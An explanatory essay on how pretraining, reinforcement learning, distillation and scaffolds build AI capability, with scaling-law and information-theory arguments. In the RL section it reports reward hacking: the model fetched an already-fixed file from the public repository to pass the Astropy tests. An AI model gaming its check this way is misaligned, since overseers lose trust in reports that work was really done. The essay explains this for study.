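# Pretraining scale, reinforcement learning, distillation and agents as paths to general AI capability

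## Four ways of making AI systems more capable

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network affect each other. Developers have four main ways of making such a model more capable. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token over a very large body of text and other data. Reinforcement learning (RL) has it attempt tasks and adjusts its weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. Distillation trains it on the output of another model. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps without changing its weights. A model that works through a scaffold towards a goal over many steps is called an agent.

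Developers now combine all four, and researchers disagree about how close any of them can get to general AI. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* says the large laboratories are betting that RL on millions of checkable tasks will more or less produce general intelligence. Others think language models are a dead end however large they grow. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* counts Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, among them.

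### The making of one model

MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, went through every stage. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, describes the stages in unusual detail. One repair task in the report is small enough to follow from start to finish. The model had to correct a misleading error that Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, gave when a program removed a required column from a time series.

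Pretraining starts from random weights. The network is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Xiaomi did this over 30 trillion tokens, first 27 trillion of text (web pages, books, academic papers, code) and then 3 trillion that mixed text with images, video and sound. To predict code and what programmers write about it, the network has to learn a good deal of Python and some idea of what an error message is for, even though the procedure doesn't specifically target bug fixing. The result, called a base model, may have most of the knowledge needed for the Astropy repair but no settled habit of repairing anything. Given a bug report, it may well write another bug report instead of a fix.

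Developers count training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb allows six FLOP per token for each weight in use. MiMo-V2.6-Pro uses only 42 billion of its 1.02 trillion weights on any one token, and the rule puts its pretraining at about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The scaling laws of pretraining relate this number to how well a model predicts. Xiaomi had to do this computation only once. Pretraining takes most of the compute for the largest of the six openly documented models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

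Mid-training continues the pretraining task on different data. Xiaomi mainly used records of agents working on coding, research and visual tasks, together with whole code repositories. It also extended the amount of text the model can take in at once to a million tokens. The model sees many examples of how to handle a bug report by searching the repository, opening the file, editing it and running the tests. The K2 Team mid-trained its largest model on about 1.9 trillion tokens, after pretraining it on 15.1 trillion. Xiaomi followed mid-training with a short round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on finished demonstrations. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), an open recipe for mid-training, recommends keeping SFT short so that the model stays responsive to RL. Both stages change the model's weights, and the developer pays for each only once.

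In reinforcement learning (RL), the model gets the bug report, a copy of Astropy from before the repair, and an isolated computer to work on. It makes sixteen separate attempts, or rollouts, without being shown the right answer. Tests are used to judge each attempt, which succeeds if the tests that failed on the old code now pass and the tests that already passed still do. Suppose four attempts succeed. Each success gets a reward of 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.25. The *advantage* of an attempt is its reward minus that average, which is +0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. Training then makes the tokens in the four successes somewhat more probable and the tokens in the twelve failures somewhat less probable. Xiaomi refined this with a grading model that compared the patches and moved credit from clumsy successes to clean ones. If all sixteen attempts fail, every advantage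 is zero and the training software discards the group, so this kind of RL needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

Each training step used 1,568 tasks, with sixteen attempts at each and roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per attempt. The run cost $2.6 million. About an eighth of that went to grading, and the rest was split almost evenly between generating the attempts and training on them. During the run, the model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Here too, training changes the model's weights, and the developer pays for it once.

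The weak point is the check, because a copied fix passes the tests as well as one the model wrote itself. In one attempt at the Astropy repair, the model downloaded the newer file, which already contained the fix, from the project's public repository. This is usually called reward hacking, and Xiaomi had to restrict network access and cancel the reward in confirmed cases.

Distillation came next. In its simplest form, a student model learns from text that a teacher model has written, as in SFT. Xiaomi trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, this way on the larger model's work. Its score on SWE-bench Pro, another set of repair tasks, rose from 32.0 to 44.6, and then to 47.6 after RL. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro itself, Xiaomi used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher scores every token, whereas RL starts from a single score for an attempt of a hundred thousand tokens. *GLM-5*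 (2026) gives a formula for the per-token score. Suppose the student, while writing its Astropy patch, produces a token that it had given a probability of 0.2. If the teacher would have given that token 0.6, the training signal is the logarithm of 0.6/0.2, about +1.1, and the token becomes more probable. If the teacher would have given it 0.05, the signal is about −1.4, and the token becomes less probable.

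Xiaomi used specialist models as teachers, some of them in fields such as game development, where good tests are hard to write. Distillation was meant to broaden the finished model's abilities, and its DeepSWE score of 71.9 is about the same as after RL. Other developers use on-policy distillation at different stages of training. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it follows separate RL for each specialist and completely replaces the stage of RL on mixed tasks. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), which used the larger Muse Spark as teacher, reports that RL gave better results after on-policy distillation than directly after SFT. Distillation also appears under other names. The K2 Team, for example, generated its last round of SFT data mainly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, two models from other companies. Distillation changes the student's weights and is a one-time cost for the student's developer, but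 someone must already have paid for the teacher.

The scaffold (some sources call it a harness) is ordinary software that is most useful when a programmer gives the finished model a new bug, though RL already needed one for the model to make its attempts. It sends the model the bug report and a list of tools, the model writes a command, and the scaffold runs the command and sends back the output. This repeats until the model outputs that the job is finished. The scaffold changes the model's input and the actions available to it, while the weights stay fixed.

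### Costs and success rates in use

A scaffold is built once, but the steps it allows take compute at every use. Inference scaling means deliberately using more compute at this stage, through longer reasoning or more attempts; *DeepSeek-V4*, for instance, offers three levels of reasoning effort. A companion rule of thumb allows two FLOP per token for each weight in use, so an attempt of 130,000 tokens by MiMo-V2.6-Pro takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The true figure is higher, since the rule leaves out the work of relating distant parts of a long text. By this estimate, pretraining took as much compute as about 700 million attempts. Better training therefore adds little compute per use when a model has many users, whereas a scaffold that triples the number of tokens triples the compute for every use. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, 30 to 50% of a laboratory's compute goes to inference.

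More attempts help only if one of them succeeds. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k the chance that at least one of k attempts does. From n attempts with c successes, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things out of a. Four successes in sixteen give a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of 1 − 495/1820, or about 73%. A user gets the benefit of the higher figure only with some means of telling the good patch from the bad ones. Training can also move the two by different amounts. While the K2 Team trained a specialist in office work by RL, its pass@1 rose from 73.3% to 89.3% and its pass@32 from 90.7% to 98.1%.

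### General capability

A model could do very well on all these measures and still be good at little besides software. General AI capability here means the ability to do most of the intellectual tasks that people do, at human level or above, including tasks the system was not trained on. The more familiar term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no agreed definition, and how much each method seems to contribute depends on the definition used.

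*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) collects several definitions of general AI capability. Morris and colleagues require human-level performance on a wide range of tasks. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has a stricter definition, which requires a system to do nearly every cognitive task that humans can. The paper rejects both, partly because it considers human cognition not very general, and prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. A system that needed a separate course of RL for each new skill would score poorly on that measure, however many skills it had.

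*A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes the well-educated adult as its standard and scores systems from 0 to 100% on tests like those psychologists give to people. This standard is demanding because a system must match the adult across the whole profile of abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems in the 2025 study failed to do so because, though strong in knowledge, they were badly deficient in storing long-term memories. It also objects that the definition leaves open whether answering prompts is enough or a system must also act on its own. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists ten cognitive faculties and considers only what a system can accomplish, whatever the mechanism. On that view, memory stored in the scaffold presumably counts as much as memory in the weights.

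### What "important" can mean

Someone who calls one of the four methods the most important may mean that it produced most of the recent gains. They may mean that the next unit of compute would help most if spent on that method, which is what a developer with a budget wants to know. Or they may mean that no amount of the other methods would make up for its absence.

One of these claims can easily be true when the others are false. RL produced the 14 points that MiMo-V2.6-Pro gained on DeepSWE over one training run. That doesn't show that another $2.6 million of RL would add 14 more, much less that RL could have worked without pretraining. If a network with random weights made sixteen attempts at a task, all of them would fail, and it would have nothing to learn from.

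Even the historical claim may have no definite truth value. Suppose that a repair succeeds only if the model both finds the fault and carries the repair through, so that its chance of success is the product of two chances. In a new generation of the model, better pretraining raises the chance of finding the fault from 0.2 to 0.8, and better RL raises the chance of carrying the repair through from 0.25 to 0.75. Success goes from 0.05 to 0.60, a gain of 0.55. How much of the gain belongs to each depends on which improvement one counts first:

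| Counted first | Gain from pretraining | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.15 (27%) | 0.40 (73%) |
| RL | 0.45 (82%) | 0.10 (18%) |

There is no factual reason to prefer either row. Averaging them gives 0.30 to pretraining and 0.25 to RL (the Shapley value in game theory), but this is a convention for sharing credit and does not predict what would happen if a developer stopped doing one of the two. If either chance were zero, the product would also be zero, so all the credit could be assigned to either method.

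Real measurements show the same problem in a different form. Xiaomi ran Qwen3.5-9B in seven scaffolds, before and after distillation from MiMo. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, the original weights scored 36.4 in one minimal scaffold and 60.6 in another, mini-swe-agent, so the change of scaffold seems to add 24 points. After distillation, the same two scaffolds gave 63.9 and 65.3, so the change seems to add less than two. Each change on its own brought a gain of at least 24 points, but both together brought only 29. The gains partly overlapped here, whereas in the multiplication example each method made the other more valuable. Any percentage for "the contribution of scaffolds" would therefore need to be reported with the weights used.

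### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on the three claims. Theoretical arguments can show what a method could or could not learn in principle, if their assumptions hold for real systems. Controlled experiments, in which researchers vary one ingredient and hold the rest fixed, can show cause and effect, though usually in models much smaller than the leading ones. Comparing one model's performance in different scaffolds isolates what the scaffold adds to that particular model.

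The record of released models shows what happened at full scale. A common measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. But companies tend to change several ingredients between releases, so the record alone seldom shows which change caused a gain. Tests of transfer are the most direct evidence about generality because they show whether a gain extends to tasks outside the training. Expert opinion can reflect unpublished results that outsiders cannot otherwise learn about, as well as the experts' own hopes and commercial interests.

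## Theoretical arguments about what each method can learn

Two theoretical arguments about pretraining and RL reach opposite conclusions. One is that RL gives a model too little information per unit of compute to build general ability, so most of that ability has to come from pretraining. The other is that a model that learns by imitating people can't get far beyond them unless it learns from its own experience.

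### How much information each method supplies

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, made the case against RL in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that an hour of next-token prediction gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much information to learn from as an hour of RL.

The unit of information is the bit, which is what the answer to a yes-or-no question provides when both answers are equally likely. Learning that an event of probability p has happened yields log₂(1/p) bits, so less likely events yield more. At the start of pretraining, a model gives every token in its vocabulary about the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token of text yields 16.6 bits. The yield falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is. Ord guesses that it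 is about 3 bits for most of the run, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable. As a check, he assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² weights, which can store 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on 10¹³ tokens. That is 3 bits of storage per token, though storage capacity is only loose evidence of how much a model has learned.

If an RL attempt earns a plain pass or fail, and the model succeeds with probability p, the average yield is

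H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is never more than one bit. Four successes in sixteen, as in the Astropy example, give 0.81 bits per attempt. If only 1% of attempts succeed, the yield is 0.08 bits, because failure was almost certain anyway.

If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, those 0.08 bits come to 0.000008 bits per token. Pretraining yields about 125,000 times as much if we assume, for round numbers, one bit per token. At a success rate of 50%, the factor is 10,000 for attempts of that length and a million for attempts of a million tokens, which Ord thinks the hardest tasks of 2025 already required. His own figure of 3 bits per token for pretraining would triple all these factors. One training step of MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 25,088 attempts (1,568 tasks with sixteen attempts each) and used about 3.3 billion tokens. With pass-or-fail rewards, it could have yielded at most 25,088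 bits, or about three kilobytes. Pretraining on the same number of tokens would have yielded around 400 megabytes at one bit per token.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, gives two reasons why RL provides little information per FLOP. Long attempts mean fewer samples per FLOP, and a low success rate means fewer bits per sample. He illustrates the second with a model completing the phrase "The sky is". In pretraining, the training data supplies the right word, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make that word more likely. In RL, a model with random weights makes something like 100,000 guesses before it finds the right word. The table compares the two kinds of feedback for an answer one token long.

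| Chance of the right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

RL does better in the bottom row, but Patel thinks most of training happens near the top. He reads the scaling laws as implying that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same compute. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would then take as much compute as going from 1% to 10%, and rewards would be informative only late in training.

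Ord stresses that all these figures are upper limits, so a model may learn much less from either method. A developer can raise the limit for RL by giving partial credit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits of information, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few.

### Whether the bits are equally useful

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, initially agreed with this reasoning but couldn't reconcile it with how well RL works. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), he notes that RL often brings strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which pretraining almost never does. His explanation is that the two methods provide different kinds of information. Most of what a model learns from a bug report concerns the reporter's phrasing, which is irrelevant to the repair, while the reward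 concerns only whether the repair worked. Twenty bits are enough to pick one behaviour out of a million, so if the base model is already capable of the right behaviour, a small number of relevant bits could be enough to select it.

Millidge supports this by comparing RL with SFT on a model's own successful attempts. This kind of SFT uses data from the same source and takes a signal from every token, yet it works less well. He concludes that the objective makes the difference, because predicting every token adds noise that hides the signal about success. But RL also adjusts every token of a successful attempt, and if the model makes fresh attempts at each step, both methods push the weights in the same average direction on a given task. The main difference is that RL also uses the failures, and subtracting the average reward cancels much of the random variation in the update. This fits Millidge's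 broader claim that the ratio of signal to noise matters more than the number of bits, but it gives little support to his explanation of where the noise comes from.

He doesn't dispute the shortage. He thinks RL works when the required change is only a few bits away from the base model, and that it could never teach a model language from scratch. Mid-training therefore helps in two ways: it raises the success rate until rewards carry information, and it reduces how much RL has to change. Patel also accepts that reward bits are unusually valuable, since internet text rarely includes the thinking that led someone to notice and correct a mistake. But he replies that a model can collect those bits only once it succeeds fairly often.

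### Imitation and experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game of Go, and Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on RL, argue that imitating humans can make a system competent at many things but probably not superhuman at most of them. They say developers have used up, or soon will, most of the text that could improve a strong model, and no text contains theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered yet. Any fixed recipe for synthetic data will fall behind as the model improves, whereas an agent learning from experience generates new data as it gets stronger, because it gets into new situations. Silver and Sutton add that the reward must come from the consequences of an action. If a human rater judges the action in advance, the agent can't learn strategies that the rater fails to appreciate.

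The leading example for advocates of reinforcement learning is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof took a similar approach to mathematics, starting from about 100,000 formal proofs and generating 100 million more with a proof-checking system.

Training a model to predict human text doesn't necessarily limit it to human level. If 60% of writers answer each question in a set correctly, a model that predicts their text perfectly gives each right answer a probability of 0.6. If it always picks the most probable answer, it gets every question right, while the average writer gets 60%. A model can also combine knowledge that no one person has. Much text also records things its writers observed but couldn't have predicted, such as experimental results,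 so predicting the text can take more skill than writing it did.

The limit of imitation appears when most writers make the same mistake, because the model then makes it every time. Silver and Sutton point out that a system trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. But the training data may still contain evidence against the shared belief. Dwarkesh Podcast's *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* (RLVR is RL with automatically checked rewards) gives the example of Mercury's orbit, which drifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers knew this long before Einstein explained it in 1915. A model trained on everything written up to 1914 would have had the anomaly in its data, but finding the explanation would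 have depended on how well it reasoned. Ord expects progress from imitation to slow near the top of the human range, much as a country's growth slows once it has caught up with richer ones. The argument seems to support a slowdown of this kind better than a hard ceiling.

AlphaZero is a poor guide to what RL can do from a random start in other fields. When two random players meet at Go, one of them wins, so even the first game provides something to learn from. Self-play then keeps the success rate close to 50%, where a win or loss carries the most information. Go programs of this kind also search through possible continuations. *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with a researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, explains that this search suggests a better move at every turn. A 200-move game therefore supplies 200 corrections as well as a result.

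A random network that attempts the Astropy repair has none of these advantages. Even if the answer were only ten tokens long, the network would produce it once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Every attempt in even the largest feasible run would fail, so the weights would never change. Silver and Sutton say that older RL programs never progressed from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones, but they consider today's technology a sufficient foundation for what they propose. Silver's company has since taken a more radical approach, training by RL with no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital. This approach will need environments in which an untrained network sometimes succeeds.

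Experience can also be hard to obtain. Silver and Sutton concede that a new drug still requires trials that nobody can complete overnight. Some digital tasks are also hard to practise at scale. Patel observes that a thousand agents can practise on identical copies of a code repository, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents that practised on its checkout page. Some scientific ideas have taken far longer to test. Aristarchus put the sun at the centre in antiquity, which implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the earth moves, but no one measured that shift until 1838.

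### Distillation and scaffolds in the same terms

Distillation largely removes RL's shortage of information per episode. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares RL to playing chess without a coach, where the player learns the result of each game but not which moves decided it. SFT on a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. In on-policy distillation, the coach grades every move the novice makes. In one example, the student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, overlooking that the cubes melt. The teacher's scores penalize the tokens that begin this line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it follows from what came before. A single reward of 0 couldn't show where the mistake was. In one comparison by the developers of the Qwen models, distillation used about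 a tenth of the compute that RL did.

But these bits measure agreement with the teacher, not success. Once the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher, the logarithm of the ratio is zero everywhere and learning stops, so the student keeps the teacher's errors. On-policy distillation also shares a weakness with RL, since the teacher can score only what the student writes. Thinking Machines therefore begins with SFT, which can make the student likely to produce tokens it otherwise never would.

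The limit on what a distilled model can learn rises if its teacher improves. AlphaZero in effect distilled from itself: the network combined with search chose better moves than the network alone, the network learned to match those moves, and the next round of search started from a stronger network. Language models have no search procedure that reliably improves each token, so the student needs a better teacher from somewhere else.

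A scaffold adds information to the model's context, the text it can take in at once, without changing the weights. This information can be very dense. An error message that names the faulty line carries far more information about the Astropy bug than the reward from a failed attempt does. Silver and Sutton note that a language model able to append tokens to its own context can in principle execute any algorithm. Fixed weights therefore don't predetermine what a model with a scaffold could compute, although in practice they determine which algorithms it will carry out.

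The model loses what it works out in this way when the context ends, unless the scaffold saves notes and later puts the right ones back. Patel describes optimists who expect contexts to grow long enough to hold six months of experience on a job. Continual learning, meaning updating the weights during use, might then be unnecessary. Silver and Sutton's definition of RL allows for this, because it includes adaptation within the context as well as changes to the weights.

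### What counting bits leaves open

Nobody knows how many bits a given skill takes to learn. If RL supplies 10,000 times fewer bits per FLOP than pretraining, but a skill needs 10,000 times fewer bits once the base model is good, the two factors cancel. Even if they didn't, a constant shortage of bits wouldn't change the rate of progress. Each level of performance would take 10,000 times more compute, but each further tenfold increase in compute would improve performance as much as before. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's results that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. A constant shortage of bits can't explain a gap that widens with scale. Longer attempts as training proceeds might explain some of it, because they spread each reward over more tokens.

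The theoretical arguments are weakest on how general the learned abilities will be. Ord's best guess is that the shortage of bits in RL limits the breadth of a model's abilities but not their depth. DeepMind's Atari programs became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually interfered with learning another. Ord expects models that rely more on RL to show fewer of the unplanned abilities that users kept finding in GPT-3 and GPT-4. Millidge also expects uneven abilities, but he attributes them to the narrow choice of tasks. He thinks pretraining seems to generalize further only because predicting text involves so many different tasks. If he is right, RL on a much wider range of tasks should produce much broader abilities. Millidge said in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a discussion Patel published, that some generalization from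 RL is already visible in practice.

The disagreement is about what the rewarded attempts have in common. Ten thousand successful repairs could teach a model ten thousand separate tricks or one general habit, such as checking its work before it finishes. The rewards contain the same number of bits in both cases. Patel suspects that the model usually learns the tricks, because it finds shortcuts far more often than careful general procedures, and RL can reinforce only what the model tries.

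## Experiments on the scale of pretraining

Ord and Patel both assume that a model pretrained with more compute predicts text better, and by a predictable amount. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers vary the size of the model and the amount of training text and keep the rest of the training setup fixed. They measure the loss, which is the average over many tokens of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. The loss is Ord's yield per token expressed in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

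### Fitting a scaling law

The method goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights) and found that the loss fell along smooth power laws as they increased the parameters, the data or the compute. Doubling the parameters, with data to spare, cut the loss by about 5%. They also derived the rule of six FLOP per token for each parameter. Running the network on one token takes a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. For N parameters and D tokens, the compute is therefore

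C ≈ 6ND.

Such a law helps a developer plan a run that it can afford only once. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. In one of three analyses, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each. On a fixed budget, a larger model is trained on fewer tokens, and the loss was lowest at an intermediate size. They fitted a line to the nine best sizes and extended it to the budget used for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. That budget was almost 200 times the largest of the nine. The line implied that Gopher should have been a quarter of its size and trained on four times as much data. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens against Gopher's 280 billion and 300 billion, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.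 Correctly predicting the result of an expensive run is much better evidence for a scaling law than fitting a curve to finished runs.

With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times the data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both by the same factor. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to how the earlier runs had lowered the learning rate. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) instead attributes it mainly to the 2020 study's leaving the parameters that encode the vocabulary out of its count of model size. In the 2024 paper's own tiny runs, leaving them out reproduced the older result, while changing the learning-rate schedule didn't. Those parameters make up much of a small model and very little of a large one, so omitting them distorted the forecast for large models.

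The Chinchilla law gives the loss as a sum of three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss from the part of text that no model could predict, the second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them badly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The original fit implied an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The corrected fit implies about 20, but for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more it is consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40.

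Suppose a developer starts from Chinchilla and spends a hundred times the compute, divided evenly between parameters and tokens.

| | Chinchilla | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Unpredictable part | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Cost of too few parameters | 0.0815 | 0.0366 |
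| Cost of too little data | 0.0752 | 0.0324 |
| Loss | 1.9739 | 1.8862 |

The first loss is about 2.8 bits per token, close to Ord's guess of 3. The hundredfold increase lowers it by only 4.4% (0.088 nats), but this is more than half of the loss that any model could remove. The typical probability of the right token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%. Because probabilities multiply along a text, a typical passage of 100 tokens becomes about 6,400 times more probable.

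A further hundredfold increase would lower the loss by another 0.039. The formula therefore predicts that returns shrink steadily but never reach zero, as long as there is fresh text. Its estimates of the size of those returns are less reliable. With the original constants, the first gain would have been 0.115 instead of 0.088. *Skaling* (2026), which tests several formulas on large sets of training runs, reports that the Chinchilla formula's errors are three to seven times larger far outside the fitted range than inside it.

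### The supply of text

That further increase would also take the training data from 14 trillion tokens to 140 trillion. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later revised), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024 (95% interval 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). They think developers can use only 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text without hurting performance. At the central estimate, this leaves 50 to 200 trillion tokens, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro's 27 trillion tokens of pretraining text would already be an eighth to a half of that. If trends continued, the largest runs would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. Paying people to write more would hardly help, because ten million people typing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

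The obvious remedy is to train on the same text several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained a model of 8.7 billion parameters for four passes, or epochs, over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. They fitted a formula in which R repetitions of U tokens are worth

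U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

fresh tokens. Four epochs (three repetitions) are then worth about 3.7 epochs of fresh text, sixteen are worth about 10.5, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16.

This formula is too optimistic when text is repeated many times, because it can't represent a loss that rises with repetition. A model that sees the same text too often begins to memorize it and gets worse at predicting anything else, which is called overfitting. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added a penalty to the Chinchilla law that grows with the number of repetitions and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. They then used three laws to choose a model size and number of epochs for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and trained the resulting models. The Chinchilla law, which treats repeated text as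 new, gave 700 million parameters and ten epochs, for a loss of 3.02. The 2023 formula gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, for a loss of 2.96. The new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, for a loss of 2.88.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition by comparing models trained on repeated text with matching models trained on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300. For 500 million unique tokens, their fitted law predicts that loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and that more compute beyond this point makes the model worse. This limit must depend on the training recipe, since Lovelace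 and colleagues were still making gains with a model thirteen times that size on the same number of tokens.

### More compute than data

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how far a better training recipe could raise the limit. They note that web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. To simulate a future in which compute is abundant relative to data, they limited the training data to 200 million tokens. With the standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of epochs.

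They first increased weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step and so makes memorizing harder. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the standard recipe. They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Such an ensemble does better than one large model, possibly because each member picks up different patterns. Combining the two changes gave an estimated limit of 3.17 for infinitely many models of infinite size. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that limit, and 3.75 times as much to match the best ensemble they trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters.

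An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one model, but distillation largely solves this problem. A single 300-million-parameter model, trained on the original text and on text generated by an ensemble of eight such models, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

These gains carried over to three tests of elementary science and physical common sense, which Kim and colleagues didn't look at until they had chosen their recipes. The best ensemble beat the best standard model by 9% on average. The main doubt is whether the advantage holds at larger scale, since their largest data set had 1.6 billion tokens and MiMo-V2.6-Pro's was almost 20,000 times larger. They predict that it will persist as the amount of text grows, but they base this on curves fitted to four points each. Even if it did persist, by the Chinchilla formula a fivefold increase in data from 14 trillion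 tokens would lower loss by only about 0.015.

### Synthetic text

The other response to scarcity is to have models write more text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes two methods. A model can rephrase a web page as clear prose or as questions and answers, or it can write textbook-style text without a source page. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared prompts, generator models and source texts, and used the best combination to produce 486 billion tokens. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) had a model rewrite each real document many times as an encyclopedia article, and mixed the rewrites with the originals.

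A model can learn more from a rewritten page even if the rewrite adds no new facts. A second epoch adds none either, yet it is worth nearly as much as fresh text, so models evidently don't extract everything from one reading. A rewrite provides another reading without the identical wording that encourages memorizing. If the model that does the rewriting has learned from far more text than the student, some of the benefit may come from that extra text.

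One experiment by Kim and colleagues rules this out. They trained a 300-million-parameter model only on the 200 million tokens and had it generate new text. They then trained a fresh model of the same size on that text mixed with the original. The second model clearly outperformed the first and roughly matched the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Mixing in the original text matters because models trained on generated text can lose rare knowledge. *RePro* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which successive models, each trained on the last one's output, quickly degenerated this way. Code can also make up for a shortage of prose. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could double the effective amount of data, even when they tested only on natural-language tasks.

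### From loss to task scores

The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a difference of 1.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. A small change in loss can accompany a large change in a test score for two reasons.

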